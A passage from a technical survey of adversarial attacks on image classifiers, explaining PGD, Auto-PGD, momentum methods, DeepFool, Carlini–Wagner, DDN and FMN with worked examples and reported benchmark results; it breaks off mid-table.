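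Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses larger steps and relies on the clipping to stay within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack, and they started each run from a random point inside the allowed region. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, treat that random start as the only difference between PGD and the basic iterative method. (The name comes from general optimisation. An attacker climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative.)

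Very few steps are enough to fool an undefended network. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a limit of 4/255 and a step size of 1/255. The median image was misclassified after three steps. Most of what follows therefore concerns models trained to resist attack, where the details of the method matter more.

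### Returning to the allowed region

Projection means moving a point that has left a region to the nearest point inside it. For L∞ the region is a box, so the attacker handles each entry of the perturbation separately:

$$\delta_i \leftarrow \max(-\varepsilon, \min(\varepsilon, \delta_i)).$$

For L2 the region is a ball. If the perturbation is too long, the attacker shrinks all its entries by the same factor:

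$$\delta \leftarrow \delta \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\varepsilon}{\|\delta\|_2}\right).$$

An L2 attacker also changes the step, and moves along the gradient divided by its L2 length instead of along its signs.

Either way, the attacker then clips x + δ to the range from 0 to 1. This can't push δ over the budget, because the original value lies in that range and clipping only moves the new value closer to it. Under L∞, the two clips together give the nearest valid point. Under L2, clipping after rescaling can leave some of the budget unused. Suppose ε = 0.5, a step gives δ = (0.5, 0.5), and the first pixel can rise by only 0.1. Rescaling gives about (0.354, 0.354), and clipping then gives (0.1, 0.354), although about (0.1, 0.49) is also allowed and is closer to (0.5, 0.5).

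The whole L∞ attack fits in a few lines:

```
repeat R times:
    δ = random values between -ε and ε
    δ = clip(x + δ, 0, 1) - x
    repeat T times:
        g = gradient of the loss at x + δ
        δ = δ + α * sign(g)
        δ = clip(δ, -ε, ε)
        δ = clip(x + δ, 0, 1) - x
        if the classifier gets x + δ wrong: return x + δ
report failure
```

The check on the second-to-last line saves a lot of computation. Doldo and colleagues found that the standard PGD implementations in three popular attack libraries left it out and ran every iteration regardless.

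### Two pixels, worked by hand

In the two-pixel example from the discussion of FGSM, a perturbation $(\delta_1, \delta_2)$ raises the loss by $2\delta_1 + \delta_2 - 30\,\delta_1\delta_2$, so the gradient is $(2 - 30\delta_2,\; 1 - 30\delta_1)$. With ε = 0.1, FGSM raised both pixels and left the loss unchanged, while the best perturbation, (0.1, −0.1), raises the loss by 0.4. The table shows the steps PGD takes from the original image with a step size of 0.05.

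| Step | Gradient | Signs | New δ after clipping | Gain in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | +, + | (0.05, 0.05) | 0.075 |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.5) | +, − | (0.10, 0) | 0.20 |
| 3 | (2, −2) | +, − | (0.10, −0.05) | 0.30 |
| 4 | (3.5, −2) | +, − | (0.10, −0.10) | 0.40 |

The first step is an FGSM step at half the size. The second pixel's gradient then changes sign, so the second step undoes that pixel's change. Clipping has no effect until step 3, when the first pixel would otherwise reach 0.15.

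The same attack fails with a step of 0.08. It moves to (0.08, 0.08), where both gradient entries are negative, so the next step returns to the original image, and the attack alternates between those two points forever. Sign steps are prone to this because their length doesn't shrink as the gradient does. Tao and colleagues show this by rewriting a sign step as an ordinary gradient step in which each pixel has its own step size, $\alpha/|g_i|$. This step size grows without limit as the gradient approaches zero near a peak, whereas the usual convergence proofs require it to shrink.

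### Random starts and restarts

The example also has a second, lower peak at (−0.1, 0.1), where the loss rises by only 0.2. A run that starts at (−0.05, 0.09) goes straight to that peak and stays there. If the classifier's answer changes only when the loss has risen by 0.3, that run fails even though an adversarial example exists.

Attackers repeat the attack from several random starts and count an image as robust only if every run fails. If each run has a 5% chance of success, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 runs succeeds. Repetition doesn't help on an image where no start leads to a wrong answer.

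Mądry and colleagues measured the benefit on an MNIST network they had trained to resist PGD. The budget was 0.3 and the step size was 0.01. The table shows the network's accuracy under attack.

| | 1 run | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 steps | 91.8% | 89.3% |

The number of gradients per image rises from 40 in the first cell to as many as 2,000 in the last, and accuracy falls by 3.9 points. With 40 steps of 0.01, a pixel can move by at most 0.4, so one that starts near the wrong edge of the 0.6-wide range can't reach the other edge. This may partly explain why longer runs helped the attack.

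### Training as a contest

Mądry and colleagues used PGD mainly as a component of training. They set out adversarial training as a single problem in which the attacker's maximisation sits inside the trainer's minimisation:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

Here θ is the network's weights and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images. The inner problem is the fixed-budget attack, and the outer problem is to choose weights that keep the loss low even under the best attack. If the inner maximum is low enough for an image, no perturbation within the budget changes the classifier's answer, but guaranteeing this requires finding the true maximum.

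The trainer runs PGD on each image in a batch, then updates the weights on the perturbed images as if they were ordinary data. This doesn't obviously lower the inner maximum, because the worst perturbation changes when the weights do. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, the gradient of the loss with the worst perturbation held fixed still gives a direction that lowers the maximum. The theorem's conditions don't strictly hold here, because common network layers have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. As evidence that the procedure works anyway, Mądry and colleagues report that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily throughout training.

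The CIFAR-10 network was trained on images altered in seven steps, each changing a pixel by up to two brightness levels, with a total limit of eight levels per pixel. Each training update needs seven gradients for the attack and one for the weights, about eight times the usual computation. The resulting network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, against 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

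Training against FGSM takes less computation than training against PGD, but it failed when the limit on pixel changes was large. The networks fitted the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD. Tests that use only FGSM can also be misleading. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier defence that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. No classifier could reach that figure against a competent attack, because a limit above 0.5 lets an attacker turn any picture into the same uniform grey.

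Training can also fail when the attacks are too strong. The smallest networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD gave every image the same label, though networks of the same size learned useful classifiers from clean data. In *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) prove that for linear models, such a constant classifier is optimal when the budget is large enough. Deep networks have a different problem, which is that a small change in the weights can make a distant perturbation the worst one, as if the lower peak in the two-pixel example had become the higher one. The gradient with respect to the weights then jumps, and their bound on the size of the jump grows in proportion to ε.

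### What 100,000 starts found

The min-max formulation is useful only if attackers can solve the inner problem reasonably well, despite the loss's many local peaks.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, continuing each run until the loss levelled off. For each image, the final losses fell in a narrow range with no extreme outliers. This was true of both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, although the losses were much lower on the adversarially trained ones.

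The runs ended at different maxima. The distances between these maxima were about what one would expect between random points in the region, which is an L2 distance of about 1.4 for a CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 8/255. The angles between them were close to 90 degrees. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions are typically within about a degree of perpendicular, so by this measure the maxima were no more alike than random perturbations. Along the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point.

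Some of the successful perturbations even pointed against the original gradient (their dot product with it was negative), so a one-step attack along that gradient could not have found them. The overall match with the gradient weakened as perturbations grew.

These results suggest that an image has a great many different adversarial perturbations of similar strength, and that PGD reaches a similar loss wherever it starts. But the experiment covered only five images. It also can't rule out an isolated higher peak that gradient steps rarely reach, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge. Similar losses can still lead to different outcomes, because when an image's peaks lie near the loss at which the classifier's answer changes, a slight difference between them determines whether the attack succeeds. This would explain why 20 runs beat one on MNIST.

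### The conjecture about first-order attacks

Mądry and colleagues conjectured from the narrow range of losses that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much higher maxima than PGD. They call such attacks first-order, because the gradient is the first derivative. If the conjecture is right, a network trained to withstand PGD should withstand all first-order attacks.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, used AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that includes two improved versions of PGD, to test the models that Mądry's group had released. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from the reported 47.04% to 44.04%, and an improved PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss lowered it to 44.75% by itself. On MNIST, it fell from 89.62% to 88.50%. Almost all of that drop came from Square Attack, a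 random search that uses no gradients. Square Attack lowered accuracy to 88.56%, while the improved PGD lowered it only to 90.57%.

The conjecture was roughly right for the models that prompted it, since a much stronger set of attacks gained one to three points. The MNIST result undercuts the expectation that attackers without gradients are weaker, but it isn't strictly a counterexample to the conjecture, because Square Attack isn't a first-order method.

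An attack can reach a high loss without fooling the classifier. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, describe two perturbed versions of one image, both within 8/255. The classifier gets the first right, giving the true class 30% of the probability and no other class more than 20%, with a loss of 1.196. It gets the second wrong, giving the true class 35% and a wrong class 57%, but the loss is lower, at 1.057. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy would therefore prefer the first. The researchers also found, on three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, between 190 and 202 images that PGD failed to break but an attack with Carlini and Wagner's loss did break. PGD had reached the higher average loss on those images.

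Even if the conjecture holds for the loss, relying on it could therefore overstate a model's robustness. The gap is far larger with other defences, where an apparently robust model proves defenceless once the attack uses a different loss function. Which attack works best also depends on the dataset, the norm and whether the model was adversarially trained, as Sheatsley and colleagues found when they built 576 attacks by recombining parts of known ones.

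### What momentum adds

Plain PGD discards each gradient after one step. The momentum iterative method of Dong and colleagues, known as MI-FGSM, keeps a running total instead and steps along its signs:

$$m_{t+1} = \mu\, m_t + \frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(m_{t+1})\big).$$

The factor μ sets how much of the earlier total carries over. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm gives every step equal weight. Carlini and Wagner found that gradients can grow sharply between an image and its nearest adversarial example, so without this division the latest gradient could outweigh all the others.

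If a pixel's normalised gradient alternates between 0.6 and −0.4, plain sign steps move the pixel up and down without progress. Momentum with μ = 1 gives running totals of 0.6, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4, so the pixel moves up every time. Momentum also breaks the cycle in the two-pixel example. With a step of 0.08, the totals after the second gradient are 0.44 and −0.44, so the attack turns towards the best perturbation and reaches it in four steps.

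*The Power of Decaying Steps* (Tao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that MI-FGSM won both the targeted and the untargeted attack contests at the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2017. The method is known mostly for transfer attacks, in which an attacker computes the perturbation on one model and uses it against another. Plain iteration can transfer badly. When Tao and colleagues computed perturbations on a ResNet-50 and tested them on an Inception v3, the basic iterative method's success rate fell from 37.1% after two steps to 15.5% after twenty. They attribute the decline to step sizes that never decay, but it could also occur because the perturbations fit the first model's peculiarities more closely. Neither explanation implies that extra steps hurt an attacker who has the target's own gradients.

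### Auto-PGD

PGD requires the user to choose a step size, and a bad choice makes a model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein also observed that runs with a fixed step size soon stop improving, so using many iterations doesn't guarantee a strong attack. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, adjusts the step size based on the run's progress, so the user chooses only the number of iterations.

The update uses a momentum weight of 0.75. For L∞, with P for the projection and η for the current step size, it is

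$$z_{k+1} = P\big(x_k + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g_k)\big),$$

$$x_{k+1} = P\big(x_k + 0.75\,(z_{k+1} - x_k) + 0.25\,(x_k - x_{k-1})\big).$$

Plain PGD would move to the point z. Auto-PGD moves three quarters of the way to z and adds a quarter of its previous move. The first update is an ordinary PGD step, since there is no earlier move to add.

Auto-PGD starts with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the allowed range. A step that long moves every pixel to one end of its range, regardless of its current value. In the two-pixel example, plain PGD with this step size alternates between raising both pixels fully and lowering both fully. Auto-PGD's averaging stops this alternation, and it reaches the best perturbation in five steps without reducing the step size.

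At a series of checkpoints, the algorithm decides whether to halve the step. As fractions of the whole run, the checkpoints are at $p_0 = 0$, $p_1 = 0.22$ and then

$$p_{j+1} = p_j + \max(p_j - p_{j-1} - 0.03,\; 0.06).$$

In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints at which the attack can halve its step fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The long first interval lets the attack explore with large steps, and the closer checkpoints later on let it settle. If the attack halves its step at all eight checkpoints, the final step is ε/128, or one sixteenth of a brightness level when ε is 8/255.

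Either of two conditions triggers a halving:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The last checkpoint did not halve the step, and the best loss has not improved since then.

The second condition detects cycles that the first can miss. If the attack repeats three small rises and one large fall, exactly 75% of its steps succeed, yet it makes no overall progress.

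After halving the step size, the attack restarts from the point with the highest loss so far. Smaller steps make the search more local, so it should be near the best point found. This differs from a random restart, which begins a new run elsewhere.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained to resist L∞ attacks. The six versions used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 or 2ε, each with and without momentum, and every method was run five times for 100 iterations. With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD reduced robust accuracy more than the best of the six did on 32 of the 43 models. With two other losses, it did so on 37 and 35 models.

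Beating the best of six fixed settings is a demanding test, because a user would have to run all six to match it. The average gain over the strongest single setting was small, though. With cross-entropy, Auto-PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for momentum with a step of ε/4. On most of the models where Auto-PGD lost, the extreme step of 2ε did best. Croce and Hein attribute this to gradient masking, since huge steps behave much like a random search when gradients carry little information.

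Under the new rule, runs with more iterations had a longer exploration phase, so their loss climbed more slowly at first but ended higher. Fixed-step runs levelled off at lower losses whatever their step size.

### Step rules since Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD is still in regular use. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) uses it as part of AutoAttack to test a new defence, and *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) uses it as the inner attack for training.

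*Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Yamamura, Oe and colleagues, 2024) makes the most direct revision of Auto-PGD's step rule, using an automatic search to retune the checkpoints. In a run of 100 iterations, the first checkpoint moved from iteration 22 to 43, which nearly doubled the phase of large steps. On five CIFAR-10 models, the new checkpoints lowered robust accuracy by at most about 0.2 points. The paper's complete attack beat Auto-PGD by roughly 0.4 to 0.9 points on more than 90% of 30 robust models. Most of that advantage probably comes from its search direction, which is adapted from *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022). That method also adds part of the previous direction to each new gradient, but it recalculates the proportion at every step from how the gradient has changed.

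In 2025 Doldo and colleagues argued that a fixed step size is good enough if the attack stops when further steps would be useless. PGD with a fixed step size and no momentum is deterministic after its start, so once it revisits a perturbation, it repeats the same loop forever. They recorded a short numerical fingerprint of each perturbation and stopped the attack when one recurred. With a limit of 1,000 iterations per image, this method gave the same robust accuracy as ordinary PGD while using up to 96% fewer iterations. It saved under 2% on two CIFAR-100 models, where loops were rare.

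At a limit of 500 iterations, the attack by Doldo and colleagues also left lower robust accuracy than Auto-PGD on five of seven CIFAR models. But their Auto-PGD baseline looks too weak to show which attack is stronger. On one widely tested model, they report robust accuracy of 69.35% under Auto-PGD and 62.02% under their own attack, but Croce and Hein had reduced the same model to 61.74% using Auto-PGD with the same loss.

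Other recent proposals do shrink the steps. Tao, Dai and their co-authors give each pixel its own multiplier, which can fall during the attack but never rise, so a pixel moves less as its accumulated gradient fades. They prove that this converges when the loss has a single smooth hill within the budget, but the loss of a real network may not have that shape. They judge the method by how well its images fool models other than the one attacked. Korotkova and Katrutsa tested a Frank-Wolfe attack, whose steps also shrink. It beat plain PGD on all three of their models, but they didn't compare it with Auto-PGD. They suggest adaptive steps as a future improvement.

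The SDM attack of Liu and colleagues gives the clearest recent improvement for the same amount of computation. It uses a fixed step of 2/255 and changes the loss in stages, first lowering the true class's probability and then raising that of the strongest wrong class. With 500 iterations per image on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it succeeded on 58.79% of images, compared with 57.28% for Auto-PGD and 56.55% for PGD. It led Auto-PGD by about five percentage points against three other defences on the same dataset. The comparison may understate Auto-PGD's performance, because Liu and colleagues split its 500 iterations into ten runs of 50, and its step rule works better in longer runs. Auto-PGD was slightly ahead on the first network when the limit on pixel changes was 16/255 or higher.

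## Searching for the smallest change that works

An attacker using PGD chooses a limit on the size of the perturbation in advance, while a minimum-norm attacker looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer, which is harder to compute. Projecting an oversized perturbation back within a limit takes one line of code, but there is no such formula for moving an image to the nearest point where a deep network changes its answer.

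### A price on size

Szegedy and colleagues combined the attacker's two aims into one sum. For a chosen wrong class t, they minimised

$$c\,\|\delta\|_2 + L(x+\delta,\,t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n.$$

The first term is a price on size, and the second falls as the network becomes surer of class t. If c is very large, the cheapest choice is to leave the image alone. If c is very small, size costs almost nothing, and the solution is a large change that makes the network very confident. The attacker therefore solves the problem for a series of values of c and keeps the smallest perturbation that produces class t. (The researchers describe this as a search for the smallest c that works. With c multiplying the size, though, the smallest perturbation should come from the largest such c.)

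For each c, they used a version of L-BFGS that keeps every variable within fixed bounds. L-BFGS is a standard optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients. The method would give the exact answer if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), but a network's loss isn't, so the result is an approximation.

On AlexNet, an early deep network for ImageNet, the average distortion over 64 randomly chosen images was 0.0065. This is the root-mean-square change per value, equal to about 1.7 brightness levels, or an L2 length of about 2.5 on an input of 150,528 values. The researchers used "ostrich" as the target class for all the adversarial images they printed.

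They also used these distances to compare models. Three linear classifiers for MNIST differed only in how strongly training penalised large weights. As the penalty grew, the distortion needed to make the classifier misclassify every training image rose from 0.062 to 0.14, but the error on clean test images also rose, from 7.4% to 20%.

The method's weakness was that it was slow. When other researchers timed it on a laptop, it took more than 50 seconds to attack a single CIFAR-10 image.

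### DeepFool and the distance to a flat boundary

Those timings come from *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), which replaced the search over c with a geometric calculation. The derivation starts with a linear classifier that computes a single score, $s = w \cdot x + b$, and picks one class when the score is positive and the other when it is negative. The images that score exactly zero form a flat surface, or hyperplane.

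A perturbation δ changes the score by w · δ. For a given L2 length, the score falls fastest if δ points directly against w, and each unit of length then lowers it by $\|w\|_2$. The distance to the boundary and the shortest perturbation that reaches it are therefore

$$\frac{|s|}{\|w\|_2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \delta = -\frac{s}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w.$$

Suppose the score is 0.6 and the weights are (3, −1, 0.5). Then $\|w\|_2$ is about 3.20, so the distance is 0.6 / 3.20 ≈ 0.187. The perturbation is about (−0.176, 0.059, −0.029). It lowers the score by 0.527 + 0.059 + 0.015, or 0.6 allowing for rounding.

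This calculation reverses the one-step attack. An FGSM user fixes the budget and multiplies it by a norm of the gradient to predict the gain. Here the attacker knows the gain needed, 0.6, and divides it by the same norm to find the smallest budget. When the change is measured in L∞, that norm is 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5, so every value has to move by 0.133. When the change is measured in L1, the norm is 3, and only the first value moves, by 0.2. The smallest L2 and L∞ changes that cross the boundary are dense for the same reason that the one-step attacks are.

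With several classes, each wrong class k has its own boundary, where its logit equals the logit of the current class y. The distance to that boundary is the gap between the two logits divided by the length of the gap's gradient:

$$d_k = \frac{|z_k - z_y|}{\|\nabla z_k - \nabla z_y\|_2}.$$

The attacker computes this distance for every wrong class and moves toward the nearest boundary, which may not be that of the second most likely class. In the earlier cat picture, the logits are 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for ship, so dog trails cat by 2 and ship trails it by 4. If the gradient of the dog–cat gap has length 4 and that of the ship–cat gap has length 10, the distances are 2/4 = 0.5 and 4/10 = 0.4. Ship is therefore the easier target, although the network assigns it a lower probability than dog.

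A deep network's boundaries curve, so the formula gives only an estimate. DeepFool moves the image to the estimated boundary, computes new gradients there and repeats until the answer changes. Suppose the score along one direction is $0.6 - 3t + 2t^2$, which reaches zero at t ≈ 0.238. The first straight-line estimate is 0.6/3 = 0.2. The score there is still 0.08 and its slope is −2.2, so the second step adds 0.036 and reaches 0.236. Further steps would get closer to the boundary without crossing it. DeepFool therefore multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02, which in the example gives 0.241, just past the boundary.

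Moosavi-Dezfooli and his co-authors found that their DeepFool attack usually needed fewer than three iterations to change the classifier's label. On a CIFAR-10 network, the average perturbation was 2.3% as large as the image in L2 norm, compared with 2.4% for the L-BFGS attack, and took about 1.1 seconds to compute. On GoogLeNet, the average perturbation was 0.19% as large as the image, compared with 4.7% for FGSM.

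The comparison makes FGSM look worse than it should. The researchers gave FGSM one ε for the whole dataset, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of images, so most images received a larger change than they needed. They also measured the changes in L2, which puts FGSM at a disadvantage because it is an L∞ attack. When they compared L∞ sizes instead, the gap on the CIFAR-10 network shrank from a factor of about five to three.

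DeepFool stops as soon as the classifier gives a wrong answer. Each step heads for the boundary that appears nearest from the current point, and nothing in the method pulls later steps back towards the original image. When the loss is strongly curved, DeepFool can therefore end up much farther from the original than the closest adversarial example is.

### The Carlini and Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to the penalty method and rebuilt each part of it. Their L2 attack minimises

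$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big).$$

The function f measures how far the target class t's logit is below the highest other logit. For the cat picture with "dog" as the target, f is 5 − 3 = 2. If a perturbation changes the cat logit to 3.9 and the dog logit to 4.1, dog leads by 0.2. With κ = 0, f has reached its floor of zero, and only the size term still has a gradient. The optimiser then shrinks the perturbation until cat is about to take the lead again, so the search settles next to the boundary.

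The confidence term κ sets how far the target class must lead before the optimiser stops increasing that lead. With κ = 5, dog must lead by 5. A larger lead takes a larger perturbation, so an attacker who wants the smallest one sets κ to zero. Larger values are useful in transfer attacks. Between two MNIST networks trained on different halves of the data, the share of adversarial examples that fooled both rose steadily with κ and approached 100% at κ = 20.

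To keep the pixel values valid, Carlini and Wagner optimise a new variable w in place of δ:

$$x + \delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w) + 1\big).$$

The function tanh lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel stays between 0 and 1 whatever value w takes. Clipping the image after every step instead interferes with optimisers that remember earlier steps. Clipping inside the objective creates flat regions, where a pixel far out of range has zero gradient and the optimiser has no signal to bring it back. In tests on MNIST with random targets, clipping inside the objective gave larger perturbations, with an average L2 length of 4.11. But clipping after each step gave 3.41, slightly smaller than the 3.47 for tanh, so the change of variables is more a convenience than a way to strengthen the attack.

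In this version c multiplies the loss instead of the size, so the attacker wants the smallest c that works. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. It always succeeded when c was above 1, but the perturbations were larger. Carlini and Wagner find c by binary search, lowering it after a success and raising it after a failure. The smallest working c gave a perturbation within 5% of the best attainable size for 70% of images and within 30% for 98%.

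For each value of c, they ran 10,000 iterations of Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size of each variable according to its past gradients. Plain gradient descent and momentum found equally small perturbations but took longer. Their comparison of objectives used 20 values of c, so one attack on one image could take 200,000 iterations.

### Seven objectives

Carlini and Wagner tried seven choices of f. The table gives results on MNIST for four of them, using the tanh variable. The average lengths cover only successful attacks.

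| Objective, for target t | Random target: L2 | Success | Hardest target: L2 | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between logits | 3.47 | 100% | 6.03 | 100% |
| Cross-entropy | 4.35 | 100% | 7.76 | 100% |
| Gap between probabilities | 3.22 | 44% | 2.93 | 18% |
| Shortfall of t's probability from 0.5 | 4.03 | 55% | 3.55 | 24% |

They call cross-entropy the worst of the seven objectives. It gave the largest perturbations of the four that always succeeded, but an attacker might reasonably prefer it to the three that often failed. The small perturbations in the third row come from the easier cases, since the attack failed on the rest.

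Their explanation is that no single c suits the whole search. When they moved in a straight line from an image to its adversarial example, the target's logit rose almost linearly, so its gradient stayed roughly constant. The target's probability followed an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at first and then steep. To get off the flat part, the attacker needs a c larger than one divided by the curve's gradient. But that gradient can grow about 500,000-fold on the way to the adversarial example, so the same c soon becomes far too large. The size term then has almost no effect, and the optimiser moves in whatever direction lowers the loss fastest.

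That argument works well for objectives built on probabilities, but it is less convincing for targeted cross-entropy. There, the derivative with respect to the target's logit is $p_t - 1$, which is close to −1 at the original image because $p_t$ is close to zero. The gradient does vanish in untargeted attacks that raise the loss of the true class, because the network often gives that class a probability very close to 1. A likelier problem in the targeted case is that cross-entropy continues to reward extra confidence after the answer has changed. It also rewards lowering the logit of every other class, including those that already score below the target.

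### Why L∞ needs a different penalty

The obvious L∞ attack would replace the squared L2 length with $\|\delta\|_\infty$. Carlini and Wagner found that this works badly, because the L∞ norm depends only on the largest entry. If one entry is 0.5 and another is 0.499, the penalty pushes down the first and has no effect on the second. The loss term can then raise the second above 0.5, and the penalty then acts only on the second. The search alternates between the two and makes little progress.

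They replaced the norm with a penalty on every entry that exceeds a threshold τ:

$$\text{minimise} \quad c\, f(x+\delta) + \sum_i \max(|\delta_i| - \tau,\, 0).$$

The threshold τ starts at 1. Whenever the attack succeeds with every entry of the perturbation below τ, the attacker multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from the current solution. The smallest threshold that still allows a solution gives the L∞ distance. The attack reduces all entries above τ together, and entries below τ add no penalty, so the perturbation can spread over the whole image.

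### Results on Inception v3

Carlini and Wagner compared their attacks with earlier ones on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that Inception v3 had classified correctly. Each cell gives the average size of the successful perturbations and the success rate. For the hardest target, they took the worst result out of 100 randomly chosen classes.

| Attack | Norm | Untargeted | Random target | Hardest target |
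|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | L2 | 0.32 (100%) | 0.96 (100%) | 2.22 (100%) |
| DeepFool | L2 | 0.91 (100%) | – | – |
| Carlini–Wagner | L∞ | 0.004 (100%) | 0.006 (100%) | 0.01 (100%) |
| FGSM | L∞ | 0.004 (100%) | 0.064 (2%) | never succeeded |
| Iterative FGSM | L∞ | 0.004 (100%) | 0.01 (99%) | 0.03 (98%) |

Inception v3 takes 268,203 input values, so a perturbation with an L2 length of 0.32, spread evenly, would change each value by about a sixth of a brightness level. Whole-number pixel values can't change by so little, and Carlini and Wagner rounded their images to whole-number values before counting successes.

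The iterative attack already reached nearly every chosen class, so under L∞ the full optimisation raised the success rate by only one or two percentage points. Its main benefit was that it needed 40% less change than the iterative attack for random targets and two thirds less for the hardest ones.

On CIFAR-10 the difference was smaller, and for the easiest target the iterative attack did better, at 0.0078 against 0.0092. The optimised L∞ attack is therefore only modestly better than taking many small sign steps. In L2 the optimised attack had a larger advantage, at least over the DeepFool results in this table.

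### Dropping the search over c

The main drawback of the Carlini–Wagner attack is that it is slow. The obvious place to save time is the repeated search over c, since the logit-gap objective doesn't seem to be the cause. Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, compared losses on ImageNet and found the logit gap not much slower to optimise than the others. The iterative sign attack, despite its reputation for speed, needed the most iterations for perturbations of equal size.

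Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, showed that the search takes so long because no default value of c suits every image and model. The best c ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$ across MNIST images, a factor of about 65,000, and adversarially trained models often needed higher values.

Their attack, DDN, has no penalty term. It keeps a current length ε, which starts at 1, and repeats four operations:

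1. Take a step of a set length along the gradient of the cross-entropy loss.
2. If the image was already adversarial before the step, multiply ε by 0.95. Otherwise multiply it by 1.05.
3. Rescale the whole perturbation so that its L2 length is exactly ε.
4. Clip the pixel values to the valid range, and round them to whole brightness levels.

The gradient controls only the direction of the perturbation, and the yes-or-no test controls its length. Near the boundary, the test alternates between yes and no. Each pair of updates multiplies ε by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so the length slowly shrinks and the search gets finer. The factor of 0.95 lets ε fall from 1 to 0.006 in 100 steps, which is small enough to find a change of one brightness level in a single value.

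Rony and colleagues compared untargeted attacks on 1,000 images from each dataset. The full Carlini–Wagner search used nine values of c. The perturbation lengths are averages over successful attacks.

| Attack | MNIST: gradients per image | L2 | CIFAR-10: gradients | L2 | ImageNet: gradients | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 54,007 | 1.40 | 36,009 | 0.154 | 21,309 | 0.469 |
| DDN, 100 steps | 100 | 1.46 | 100 | 0.150 | 100 | 0.383 |
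| DeepFool | 98 | 1.97 | 25 | 0.180 | 41 | 0.380 |

DDN needed less than 1% of the gradient computations, and its perturbations were about 4% larger on MNIST but smaller on the other two datasets. It took ten minutes instead of 35 hours for the 1,000 ImageNet photographs. DDN failed on 0.4% of those photographs after 100 steps and on none after 300. DeepFool failed on 1.5% of them and on almost a quarter of the MNIST digits.

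The ImageNet columns contradict Carlini and Wagner's table. They had found DeepFool's perturbations nearly three times as long as theirs on Inception v3, but in the rerun, on the same type of network, DeepFool's were shorter. The two groups used different images and different code for both attacks, and nobody has established which difference matters. DeepFool also had the lowest median length, 0.27 against 0.32 for DDN. Rounding may have put DDN at a disadvantage, since it had to produce these tiny perturbations in whole brightness levels. The ratio of two attacks' perturbation lengths on one network is evidently a poor guide to how the attacks compare in general.

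### One method for four norms

DDN works only for L2. It rescales the perturbation to an exact length at every step, which suits a round region but hinders the search for a good direction under other norms. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) introduces the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), which treats ε as an upper limit. Each iteration takes a PGD step within the current limit, then adjusts the limit. Only the projection depends on the norm, so the same algorithm covers L0, L1, L2 and L∞.

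FMN differs from DDN in three other ways. It uses the gap between logits as its loss. It doesn't need a starting value for ε, because it sets the limit with DeepFool's distance formula until it finds an adversarial example. For example, if the true class leads by 2 and the gap's gradient has length 4, the first L2 limit is 0.5. Once it finds an adversarial example, FMN raises or lowers the limit by a percentage that shrinks during the run, which reduces the swings across the decision boundary. A later version, *HO-FMN* (2024), tunes the attack's settings automatically.

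Pintor and colleagues measured how many forward passes each L2 attack needed to come within 10% of the perturbation size it reached after 1,000 passes. The table also gives the median final size across images. FAB is an attack by Croce and Hein that follows the boundary.

| Attack | MNIST, ordinary network | MNIST, trained against L∞ attacks | CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
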